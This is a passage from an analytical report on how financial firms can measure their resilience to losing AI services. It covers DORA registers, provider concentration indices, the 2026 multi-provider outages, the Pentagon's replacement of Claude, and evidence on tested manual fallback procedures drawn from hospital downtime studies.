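The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. *Article 8, Identification, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* requires them to identify their information and computing assets, map the links between them, and document every process that depends on an outside technology provider. Firms must also keep a register of their technology contracts in a standard format, which makes comparison easier than in the UK.

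*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (European Commission, 2024) sets out the templates for this register. A direct supplier is rank 1, its subcontractor is rank 2, and so on down the chain. For services that support critical or important functions, the firm grades its reliance from "not significant" to "full". Full reliance means that losing the service would immediately and severely interrupt the function for a long period. The firm also grades how easily it could replace the supplier and states whether it has an exit plan.

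One field comes close to covering reversibility. The firm must say whether "reintegration" of the service (bringing it back into the firm's own operations) would be easy, difficult or highly complex. But a firm could reintegrate an AI service by running a model on its own computers, so even an answer of "easy" would not show that people could do the work. The firm also doesn't have to state how long reintegration would take or provide a test result.

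The register has a column for each function's recovery time objective, in hours. A firm that has not set an objective enters 0, so averaging the column without removing the zeros will make recovery look faster than firms intend it to be.

A supervisor also can't easily count AI dependencies from the register, because none of its 19 service types, such as data analysis and cloud software, is specific to AI. A firm could record an AI claims tool and an ordinary accounting package under the same type.

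Supervisors are looking more closely at AI suppliers. In November 2025 the European authorities designated 19 technology providers as critical, which brought them under direct oversight. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are not among them, but officials said on December 2, 2026 that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify in future. They gave no timetable, and firms will remain responsible for managing their own suppliers in any case. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that supervisors are also asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks.

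Dependence on outside firms already causes many failures. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*. Almost a third were linked to third parties, according to the Spanish securities regulator CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026). These figures do not show how many incidents involved AI.

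### Dependencies that registers miss

AI often enters a firm without anyone recording it. Shelby notes that it may come inside a purchased product, or that a team may add it to a workflow without updating the register. A supplier can also add AI to a product years after the firm bought it. The EU register covers subcontractors only if they support critical or important functions, so it can omit the model behind a minor tool. If staff later use that tool for urgent claims, the firm has to notice the change and add the model to the register.

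Employees' personal AI accounts are harder to find. Suppose some of the insurer's handlers paste long medical letters into a chatbot that they pay for themselves. The insurer has no contract with the provider, so the EU register would not list the chatbot. A British firm's map should include anything an important service needs, but the firm can map only what it knows about. Handlers may not report their use if they expect punishment. Anonymous surveys, network logs and a day of work with all AI services blocked would help. If the 60 handlers settled 180 claims that day instead of 240, the insurer would know that some of what it had counted as manual capacity depended on AI.

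Code that AI has written creates a delayed dependency. Suppose an AI wrote the insurer's rules engine, which pays small claims without AI. The engine would keep running through an AI outage, but if none of the insurer's programmers understood the code, only AI could fix a fault or update the engine when the law changed. In a fault tree, "coding AI unavailable" and "rules engine needs a change" would form a cut set of two. The longer the outage lasts, the more likely it is that the engine will need a change.

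DORA's inventory should list the rules engine as a computing asset, but the entry does not show whether anyone can maintain the engine. The insurer could find out by asking a programmer to make a small, realistic change without AI, then recording how long it takes and whether the engine still passes its tests.

### When a model that still answers counts as lost

A fault tree usually treats a component as either working or failed, but silent degradation fits neither state. It can begin when a model's inputs change or when the provider alters the model. Shelby compares it to "grey failure" in computer networks, in which a component is neither fully working nor fully failed.

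British rules already go beyond the time-only tolerances that Shelby criticizes. The Prudential Regulation Authority says a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and it expects firms to test for failures of integrity as well as availability. Each firm still has to set its own limit on wrong answers.

The insurer could count a dependency as lost once its errors pass a fixed limit, even if it never goes offline. It should apply a limit to the whole chain as well as to each step, because small errors add up. If four steps each handle 99.5% of claims correctly, and their errors are independent and not caught by later steps, about 2% of claims will go wrong, or 40 of the insurer's 2,000 claims a day.

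Shelby recommends detecting degradation by watching for changes in the data a model receives and by testing the model on "canary" sets of cases with known answers. The insurer could run the same few hundred old claims through its models every morning. This would work well for detecting that a provider had changed a model, but it would not reveal that the model was failing on a new kind of claim. People would have to recheck a sample of current claims to find those failures.

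The sample may need to be large. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, a sample of 50 claims would contain two errors on average instead of one, which could easily be chance. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 instead of 20, which would be hard to dismiss. But if rechecking a claim takes as long as settling it, ten handlers doing nothing else would need 25 working days to recheck 1,000 claims. Models that a firm uses through an outside provider are even harder to monitor, because the firm cannot inspect them and the provider may change them without notice.

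Backups also work less well when a tool degrades silently. If a photo tool goes offline, the insurer's software can automatically send claims to the other tool, but wrong answers don't trigger that switch. The insurer could run both tools on every claim and have a handler investigate when they disagree. That would catch many faults in either tool, but if their shared model degraded, both could give the same wrong answer.

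## Concentration on a few AI providers and the time needed to switch

The insurer's two photo tools could fail together because both used model M. A provider failure could affect even more tools, since every tool that runs on any of the provider's models may stop at once. A concentration index measures how heavily the insurer relies on a few providers, and the switching time is how long it would take to replace one provider with another.

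### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose provider A supplies 12 of the insurer's 20 AI dependencies, provider B supplies 5 and provider C supplies 3. Their shares are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, so the index is 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445. Squaring gives most of the weight to large shares, so A accounts for about four fifths of the total. The index would be 1 if a single provider supplied everything, and with three providers it cannot fall below a third. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equally sized providers, about 2.2 in this case.

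The insurer then learns that B has no models of its own and runs its product on A's. This raises A's share to 17 out of 20 and the index to 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, equivalent to about 1.3 equal providers, although three companies still invoice the insurer. Anyone publishing the index should therefore state whether "provider" means the company that sold the tool or the one that developed the model.

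### Choosing the weights

A simple count gives a translator that handles ten claims a day the same weight as the model that decides every settlement. The insurer could instead weight providers by volume, such as their share of AI requests, or count only the six components whose failure alone would stop settlement. Suppose B supplies four of those six and A supplies two.

| Weighted by | A | B | C | Index | Index if B runs on A |
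|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dependencies | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.445 | 0.745 |
| Volume of requests | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.455 | 0.905 |
| Single points of failure | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.556 | 1.000 |

B supplies only a few of the insurer's components, but they include most of the critical ones. Because B's product relies on A's models, all six components depend on A.

The count is also the easiest version to manipulate. If the insurer bought five trivial writing aids from a fourth provider, the index by count would fall from 0.445 to about 0.325, although losing A would do as much damage as before. Volume is harder to inflate but can understate the importance of a model that the insurer rarely uses but cannot do without. The version based on single points of failure is the most useful for judging whether settlement would stop, provided the insurer has identified those points correctly.

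Different models can also share a data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, develops Grok. A customer that bought Claude and Grok as alternatives could therefore have had both running on SpaceX's equipment.

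The insurer could calculate a second index for the companies that run the computers, though it would need information that providers may not disclose. For example, Anthropic uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer would have to know how Anthropic divides its work among them. A third index could cover the countries whose governments can order a provider to stop. If A, B and C were all American, that index would be 1 no matter how many cloud companies they used.

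### Links and alternatives

Using more providers can lower the index but increase downtime. Suppose the insurer buys all six services that are single points of failure from one provider, which is down 0.5% of the time. Settlement would then stop for less than two days a year. With six independent providers, each down 0.5% of the time, the index would fall from 1 to 0.167, but settlement would stop for nearly eleven days a year because an outage at any of them would halt it.

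Using more providers helps when they are alternatives for the same step. With two independent document readers, the insurer could lose either one and still have the other. If it instead bought a document reader from one company and a fraud model from another, it would be exposed to the loss of either company. The insurer should therefore report, next to the index, how many urgent claims it could still settle after losing each provider. In the table's example, losing either A or B would leave it with the 240 claims that its handlers can settle by hand.

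Concentration across a whole industry also makes it harder to hire outside help. The insurer needs 20 people from outside the firm to catch up on its urgent claims after losing all its AI. If its competitors lost the same models on the same day, they would be trying to hire the same people.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority measured supplier concentration in their 2024 survey of AI in UK financial services. The top three outside suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, 73% of the cloud providers and 33% of the data providers. A top-three share is not enough to calculate the index, since 44% could correspond to anything from about 0.06 to 0.19, depending on how the three divide it. The survey is also two years old, and a count of named suppliers doesn't distinguish minor tools from critical ones.

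In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in major economies, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main AI-related vulnerabilities. In October 2025, it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked consistent data.

### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

Having a second provider helps most if the two rarely fail together. The providers' status pages show that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing during part of the morning of September 3. Anthropic's entry, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), opened at 6:26 a.m. Pacific time and covered Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported, citing the company's status page, that Grok's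 trouble began at 6:30. A routing error at OpenAI followed at about 7:43.

The sources give different times for when OpenAI cleared the errors that followed its first fix. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* lists the incident as closed at 9:15, while Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows it open until 9:55. Anthropic's problems ended at 9:16, so all three services were impaired together for at most about an hour and a half. Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated errors", which means some requests failed while others may have gone through. Grok's status page listed a "models outage".

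If three providers were each down 0.5% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year. A 90-minute overlap would equal more than a thousand years of that expected downtime. The 0.5% is illustrative and a partial failure is not a full outage, but the difference between four seconds and 90 minutes is so large that independence is a poor assumption for planning.

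Two of the failures may have had a common cause. SpaceXAI said an outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected Grok, and it apologized to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic was renting capacity in Memphis, and Claude's errors began within minutes of Grok's. But Anthropic mentioned only an infrastructure problem, and nobody has confirmed the connection. According to ITPro, the large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

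ITPro reports speculation that ChatGPT failed later because people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to it and overloaded it. OpenAI blamed a routing error and didn't mention overload. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, notes that users of Google's Gemini also reported problems that morning. The possibility of overload matters to anyone relying on a backup provider, because the backup will be busiest when a large competitor fails. A contract that reserves capacity at the second provider would offer more protection than an ordinary account.

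At least one organization had trouble with two providers at once. Duke University's technology office told users in *AI* (2026) that ChatGPT and other services relying on OpenAI's models might be disrupted, with no estimate of when they would recover. At 8:29 a.m. Pacific time, the office added that Claude was also having problems. Anthropic had posted its first notice two hours earlier.

### Losing two models to one order

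The government order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, so a customer using one as the backup for the other would have lost both. An index that counted each model as a separate provider would not have reflected this shared risk.

The models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, or about twelve working days, which is longer than the ten the insurer will tolerate below its minimum service. The insurer would have had to switch to other models or put people back on the work within those ten days, without knowing whether the models would return the next day, in a month or never.

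### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Few organizations have reported how long it took them to replace an AI provider, but the US Department of Defense is an exception because it had to replace one in public. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

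CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes a March 6 memo that turned this into an order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and contractors also had to stop using the products on defence work. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative. Applicants also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

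At that time Anthropic was the only company with AI models on the Pentagon's classified systems, so a concentration index for those systems would have been 1.

Forecasts of the switching time ranged from minutes to a year and a half, partly because they covered different things. A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the models themselves was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, expected the surrounding work to be slow, since even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one contractor said recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

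Palantir would have to do more than replace the model in its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting. The system's prompts and workflows had been built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would also have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers stood to lose AI agents they had created to search large amounts of data.

Some staff also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. The Air Force Research Laboratory set an earlier deadline, telling contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

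| Date in 2026 | Days since the memo | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0 | Memo orders removal within 180 days |
| June 8 | 94 | Pentagon still testing replacements |
| September 2 | 180 | Deadline |
| September 10 | 188 | Official estimates that about 90% has moved |
| October 5 | 213 | BBC reports that use has ended |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026), which reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) for its classified systems. By then, more than half of the 180 days had passed.

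Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the change, gave the 90% estimate and expected to finish by the end of September. Vincent (2026) quotes the estimate in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* but doesn't say whether it refers to systems, users or requests. The last 10% may have included the hardest cases.

News reports also differ on how late the Pentagon finished. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's report, puts the delay at about two months after a target of the end of August and attributes it to Claude's presence in many systems. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says more than a month. The shorter figure fits the dates better, because October 5 is only 33 days after the memo's deadline. The whole change took about seven months, much longer than swapping a model takes but well short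 of the longest forecast.

The date Claude left Maven is less clear. Michael said on September 10 that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", which would put the move no later than early summer. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact, according to Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Sankar's statement is compatible with Michael's but gives no date. 정 names Maven as one of the systems that contained Claude but doesn't say when Claude was removed. Michael's account is more specific, but he was responsible for meeting the deadline.

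Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. In the spring, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both are opinions from people with a stake in the change. Testing the same tasks before and after the change would give much better evidence.

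The seven months measure only switching time. The work went to other companies' AI models, and the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared them, so it never had to do all the work by hand. The clearest evidence of manual work is an official's remark to Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had previously done. The official did not say how long this took or how much work got done. CBS News quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, saying that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. The switch does not show how many targets analysts could have assessed without AI.

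Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. Using several models should lower the Pentagon's concentration index and may shorten its next switch, but it would not restore any analyst's ability to work without AI.

### Timing a switch at the insurer

The insurer could measure switching time from when a provider fails or from when managers decide to leave it, and should record which starting point it used. To decide when the switch is complete, it should apply its rule for manual operation to the new system's output and error rate. Ending the measurement when engineers install the new model would be too early. Kahn warned that Pentagon staff had learned to look for Claude's typical mistakes and might miss the different ones its replacement made.

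It should also record whether the old model kept running during the switch. The Pentagon had that overlap, but a firm whose provider shuts down overnight would not. Suppose the insurer needs 15 working days to move its settlement model to another provider. Customers might notice nothing if the old model kept running, but without it the backlog of urgent claims would grow by 160 a day and reach 2,400 by the time the new model took over. The insurer would also exceed its impact tolerance by five days.

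A rehearsal could shorten the switch. The insurer could keep a second provider under contract, send it a copy of one day's claims every few months and have handlers compare the two sets of decisions. That would reveal broken connections and unsuitable prompts before an outage, though it would not show whether the second provider had enough capacity for all the other customers who would switch to it during a large one.

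## The share of processes with tested manual procedures

Rehearsing a switch to a second provider does not test the insurer's handlers. For that, they have to follow the written manual instructions in a drill, with the AI switched off, and record the result. The share of processes with tested manual procedures measures how much of its work an organization has tried in this way:

share = processes with a tested manual procedure ÷ all processes on the list

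Suppose the insurer lists 40 processes behind its important services. It has written manual instructions for 36 of them and has drilled 24. It could truthfully tell its board that 90% of its processes have a manual procedure, although it has drilled the procedures for only 60%.

A procedure that fails a drill still counts as tested. If failures lowered the figure, managers would have a reason to avoid difficult drills, so the insurer should report how many procedures it has tested and, separately, how many passed.

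### What counts as a process

A process is a repeatable piece of work that starts with a defined input and ends with a result that a customer or another team uses. At the insurer, assessing damage is a process because it starts with photos and ends with an estimate that someone else needs, while opening the photos is a step in that process.

This definition leaves room for judgement, which can change the share a great deal. If the insurer counted its four channels for receiving claims as four tested processes instead of one, the share would rise from 24 of 40 (60%) to 27 of 43 (63%). If it instead combined its 16 untested processes into four, the share would rise to 24 of 28 (86%), with no additional procedures tested.

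The insurer should therefore settle its list of processes before the drills begin and recalculate earlier figures whenever the list changes. A merged process should count as tested only if drills have covered all of it. The insurer could also weight each process by the hours it would take to do manually. If the 24 tested processes make up 30% of those hours, the weighted share is 30%, and dividing the same work into more or fewer processes doesn't change it. Whether the denominator should include work that has no manual version is a separate problem.

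### What a manual procedure must contain

Besides a list of steps, handlers need access to data, authority to act, forms and the names of people to call. *Contingency Planning* (2024), a US government guide for hospitals that use electronic health records, recommends a written policy on when to declare a "downtime", who is in charge, how to notify everyone, and how to enter the information from paper forms once the system returns. Staff should have reliable access to the login for the backup records, which may differ from their usual one. The hospital should keep paper copies of the policy in clinical units and off site.

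The insurer's procedure for deciding a settlement would have to cover half-finished claims and state how much each handler may pay without a second signature. It would also need to include the form for recording a decision and a phone number for anyone who cannot open the policy database.

Access to data can fail without anyone noticing. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at four Sydney hospitals, where each clinical area has a computer with a backup copy of recent patient records. Staff check these computers every day, and about once a week they found that a backup somewhere in the organization had failed to update. Reading the written procedure would not have revealed these failures.

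### Five grades of evidence

An organization can test a procedure more or less thoroughly. The proposed scale below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Grade | What people do | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Document | Write the instructions | Steps that nobody had thought through | Whether anyone can follow them |
| 2. Discussion exercise | Talk through an imagined loss of the AI | Disagreements about who decides what | Whether logins and forms work |
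| 3. Walk-through | Go to their desks, log in and find the forms | Expired passwords, missing forms, outdated screens | Speed and error rate |
| 4. Live drill on part of the load | Do some of the real work without AI | Slow steps, mistakes, forgotten skills | Whether there are enough people |
| 5. Unannounced drill at minimum service for several shifts | Deliver the minimum service with whoever is on duty | Staff shortages, fatigue, poor handovers | Whether people could continue for weeks |

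Only grades 4 and 5 count as tests, because nobody does the actual work in the other grades. The insurer should report how many procedures have reached each grade, since a single percentage would hide the differences between the grades.

That difference is large at the insurer. Ten handlers could settle 40 urgent claims in a day and pass a grade 4 drill. The insurer would fail a grade 5 drill with the same instructions, because all 60 certified handlers can settle only 240 of the required 400 claims in a day. Timing a grade 5 drill would also measure the insurer's time to manual operation.

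Drilling processes separately can also hide a staff shortage. The same ten people might pass drills for five processes in five different weeks, but they could not run all five processes at once if the insurer lost its AI.

Unannounced drills are practical in at least some settings. In New York, "mystery patients" arrived without notice at community health centres to test whether staff would identify and isolate someone with a possible infectious disease. According to *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, about 95% of participants found the drills plausible. The drills exposed registration steps that delayed screening and unclear instructions on when to isolate a patient. Staff might have worked around these problems if they had known the date in advance.

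### When a result expires

A drill tests only the people, software and instructions in place that day. Its result can become outdated when staff leave or forget the procedure, or when a software update makes many of the instructions wrong. *Contingency Planning* recommends unannounced downtime drills at least once a year and a policy review at least every two years, while the Sydney procedure requires drills at least every six months. These intervals come from hospitals, and nobody has established how long a result stays valid for work that AI normally does.

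The insurer could let each test result expire after 12 months, or sooner if the process, its software or most of its staff change. Suppose 7 of its 24 results are more than a year old and another 3 predate a new claims system. That leaves 14 of the 40 processes with a current test, so the share falls from 60% to 35%.

### What 24 passes can show

Even if all 24 drills passed and all the results were current, some procedures could still be likely to fail. If each drill has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of 24 passes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with 24 passes is the one that makes this chance 5%:

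*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

This is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of drills gives a quick approximation when none has failed.

| Drills | Failures | Observed failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 24 | 0 | 0% | 12% |
| 24 | 1 | 4% | 18% |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1% |

To bring the bound down to 5%, the insurer would need 59 drills without a failure, which is more than one for every process on its list.

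A failure rate of 12% is more serious when several procedures must all work. Settling an urgent claim takes seven steps. If the manual procedure for each step had an independent 12% chance of failing, all seven would work about 41% of the time.

The bound also requires that the insurer picked the procedures, teams and days for its drills at random. If managers picked the 24 procedures because they expected them to go well, the result is almost no evidence about the other 16 processes, four of which have no written procedure. The Sydney procedure avoids some of this bias because each drill uses at least three randomly chosen clinical units and randomly chosen staff within them.

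The drills must also be independent. If all 24 teams had worked without AI on the same quiet day, the insurer would have learned less than from 24 drills on different days. A procedure that works with one team can also fail with another. If every procedure either always worked or always failed, the bound would be lower, because the insurer would be uncertain about only 12 written procedures.

### How often hospitals practise

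Hospitals provide the best evidence on practising manual work, because they often lose access to their electronic records and have to use paper. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh (2014), in *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*, surveyed US health institutions about their preparations. According to a summary in the *Topic Collection Cover Page* from ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service on health emergencies, 96% had had an unexpected downtime in the previous three years, and 70% had had one lasting more than eight hours. Three institutions reported that a downtime had injured at least one patient. Most of the surveyed institutions had put only part of a comprehensive plan in place.

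*Hospitals Largely Reported Addressing Requirements for EHR Contingency Plans* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2016) reports a larger survey, sent to a random sample of 400 US hospitals, of which about 86% replied. Of these, 95% had written plans for losing their electronic records and nearly all supplied paper forms, but only 45% had validated their plans with tests and exercises. In the previous year, 59% had suffered an unplanned disruption, and about a quarter of those said it had delayed patient care.

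The investigators did not check the answers, and they noted that hospitals without proper plans may have been less likely to reply, so the true figures could be worse. The reported figures also date from 2015, before many of the large ransomware attacks on hospitals.

A more recent survey suggests that full drills are still uncommon. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* reports a 2026 survey by the market research firm Black Book Research of 284 buyers of cybersecurity products at European hospitals. A quarter reported a full clinical downtime simulation in the past 12 months. Another 32% said their organization had never held one, had only held discussion exercises, or did not know when the last exercise took place. While 59% were confident that their hospital could run safely for 24 hours without its core records, only 14% were confident about 72 hours.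 These are buyers' opinions, not measurements, but the sharp drop in confidence is a reason to run drills that last several shifts.

Staff may also be unaware of procedures that managers believe are in place. According to *End user experiences of an electronic health records platform*, 96% of about 460 users at a Kenyan hospital felt well trained on the electronic records system, but only 27% thought there were policies and procedures for continuing care when it was down.

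All these surveys count hospitals or people. None reports the share of a hospital's processes that have a tested manual procedure, so the measure remains a proposal even in the field with the most experience with downtime.

### How well the procedures worked

*Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) studied a 300-bed US hospital that lost all its computer systems to ransomware for about 48 hours in 2016 and spent another 48 restoring them. The hospital complied with the relevant regulations and had disaster plans on file for its computer systems. Its laboratory had held some drills, but its emergency department had never held a comprehensive one.

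The researchers compared the laboratory's paper records from the downtime with its electronic records from the same period a year earlier. Eleven of 15 types of test took longer, nine of them by a statistically significant amount. The paper reports an average delay of 20 minutes, or 62%. That percentage matches the average for the 11 slower types alone, and including the four faster types would lower it to about 39%. The averages are rough because some types had fewer than ten downtime results.

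The real delays were probably much longer. Staff described delays of several hours, but the researchers could time only the work inside the laboratory because staff had rarely written down when they reported a result to a doctor. At a second hospital, none of the paper records were complete enough to analyse. The insurer could have the same problem if its AI normally records when each claim arrives and leaves, so its drill forms need a space for both times.

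Interviews with 17 employees at the two hospitals help explain the delays. Some staff knew only half the steps of a procedure and made up something "close enough" for the rest, which caused more trouble when the next shift took over. Nurses said they had received no formal downtime training and relied on senior colleagues who remembered working on paper. Those colleagues had to help others while keeping up with their own patients. Doctors kept ordering as many tests as usual, although the laboratory had lost its automation. The laboratory could normally process about 6,000 tests an hour and needed people for only 15% of them. The researchers concluded that no hospital could provide enough staff to do all the tests by hand.

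Switching to paper can also lead to errors. In an abstract for an intensive care symposium, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) examined an unscheduled downtime at King's College Hospital in London. They compared 47 patients' paper drug charts with the electronic prescriptions and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. The abstract does not give a normal error rate for comparison.

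Staff may also not use a procedure that exists. Lyon and colleagues cite an analysis of US incident reports, which found that staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it in nearly half the cases. Those reports cover only downtimes in which something went wrong, so they cannot show how often procedures fail overall.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Shelby argues that a fallback which a firm has documented but not resourced ["is not a control"]. Shelby would count human oversight as a safeguard only if the human route has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough. Shelby calls any other fallback "fictional" and says a firm that discovers one should treat it as a serious finding. By this standard, the insurer's 12 undrilled procedures should not count towards its resilience.

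The US hospital hit by ransomware supports Shelby's view, since its staff had to improvise even though its plans were compliant. An English hospital's experience complicates that view, because it shows that people can sometimes cope without a tested procedure. *What are the implications for patient safety and experience of a major healthcare IT breakdown?* (Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 16 staff and board members after the hospital lost its electronic pathology system for three weeks. Formal guidance existed, but staff relied mostly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, though staff disagreed strongly about how close it had come to a major incident.

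They could improvise because, like Ascension's nurses, they still did most of the work every day. But according to ASPR TRACIE guidance, a growing number of hospital clinicians have never used paper records, and some may never have calculated a medication drip rate. An organization that counts on improvisation relies on skills it has not checked.

The stronger objection to Shelby is that live drills can do harm. One hospital told the US investigators that it avoids them because shutting down its records unnecessarily would put patients at risk. The errors at King's College Hospital show this concern is reasonable. But a hospital that considers a planned drill with extra staff too dangerous has even more reason to worry about an unplanned outage.

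Sydney's hospitals reduced the risk by using a shutdown they needed anyway for an upgrade. They planned from March 2022 and brought in extra staff. They switched off their electronic records for about eight hours from 10 p.m. on a Friday in May, when there were no outpatient clinics or planned operations. Staff gave patients an estimated 2,700 doses of medication during the shutdown, and the hospitals reported no major incidents. Bringing the records up to date took up to six more hours.

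Even this well-prepared trial revealed 24 possible improvements. Some staff returned to the electronic system too early and had to re-enter information, and some wards did not know how to use the form for tracking patients. Of 83 staff who answered a survey, 51% did not know about the online downtime resources. A discussion exercise would probably have missed most of these problems. But the trial was a grade 4 drill, with advance notice, extra staff and a light load, so it does not show how the hospitals would manage a sudden outage at a busy time.

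Simulation is safer still, because staff can learn a procedure without endangering anyone. In *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training*, hospital staff practised on a software copy of their systems while five facilitators marked seven items as pass or fail. Some of these items, such as the usability of the interface, tested the platform more than the people. Simulation also cannot show whether a real ward or claims office has enough staff.

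The same study calculates the staff time needed for training as participants × hours ÷ 2,080, the number of hours in a working year. By that formula, a three-day drill for the insurer's 60 certified handlers would take 60 × 24 ÷ 2,080, or about 0.7 of a working year. The handlers would spend much of that time settling real claims, so less working time would be lost. Delays to other claims might be a bigger drawback than the lost time.

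A firm practising for the loss of its AI can keep the AI running as a backup, a safeguard that hospitals lack when they shut down their records. The insurer could have the AI process the same claims out of the handlers' sight, then have a supervisor compare the two sets of decisions before paying anyone. If handlers fell too far behind, managers could end the drill and use the AI's results. If even this is too risky, the insurer could stop at a walk-through and report it as grade 3.

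### Inflating the share

The easiest way to raise the share is to drill simple processes first. Changing a customer's address by hand takes minutes and a disputed injury claim may take a skilled handler days, but each adds one to the numerator. Selecting processes at random and weighting them by hours both make it harder to raise the share this way.

Announcing the test date also helps a team pass, because managers can postpone leave, call in their best handlers and clear the backlog the day before. Some notice may be necessary for safety, but the record should include how much notice the team had and whether extra people were on duty.

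AI that keeps running in supporting tools is harder to notice. The insurer might switch off its settlement model while handlers still look up policy clauses with a search tool that uses a language model. AI might also have sorted and summarized the day's claims overnight. Engineers should block all AI services during the drill and list any they left on, and the team should start with claims that AI hasn't processed.

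Finally, a team can repeat a drill until it passes and report only the last attempt. If a procedure has a 30% chance of failing each time, a team with three independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one pass. *Contingency Planning* recommends a log of all downtime testing. If the insurer's log included every attempt, an auditor could see that a procedure had passed once in three tries.

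## Functions with no manual counterpart

The share of processes with tested manual procedures is calculated over every process on the insurer's list, but some AI work has no manual version to test. Suppose the insurer adds an AI tool that compares each day's 2,000 claims with one another to find fraud rings, such as several claims for the same damaged car. That is almost 2 million pairs, and a person spending ten seconds on each would need about 700 working days to check one day's claims. Handlers have never done this work, so listing it as "untested" would wrongly suggest that a manual procedure exists and only needs a drill.

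The insurer could leave such processes out of the denominator or keep them in. In the example below, that choice changes the share by 21 percentage points.

### Work that people never did

Organizations often use AI to do more than their staff ever did. Banks, for example, must watch for signs of money laundering. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, which the Wolfsberg Group of international banks published in August 2025, notes that AI monitoring may cover products that a bank's older system did not. If the AI stopped, the bank would have no earlier method to return to for those products.

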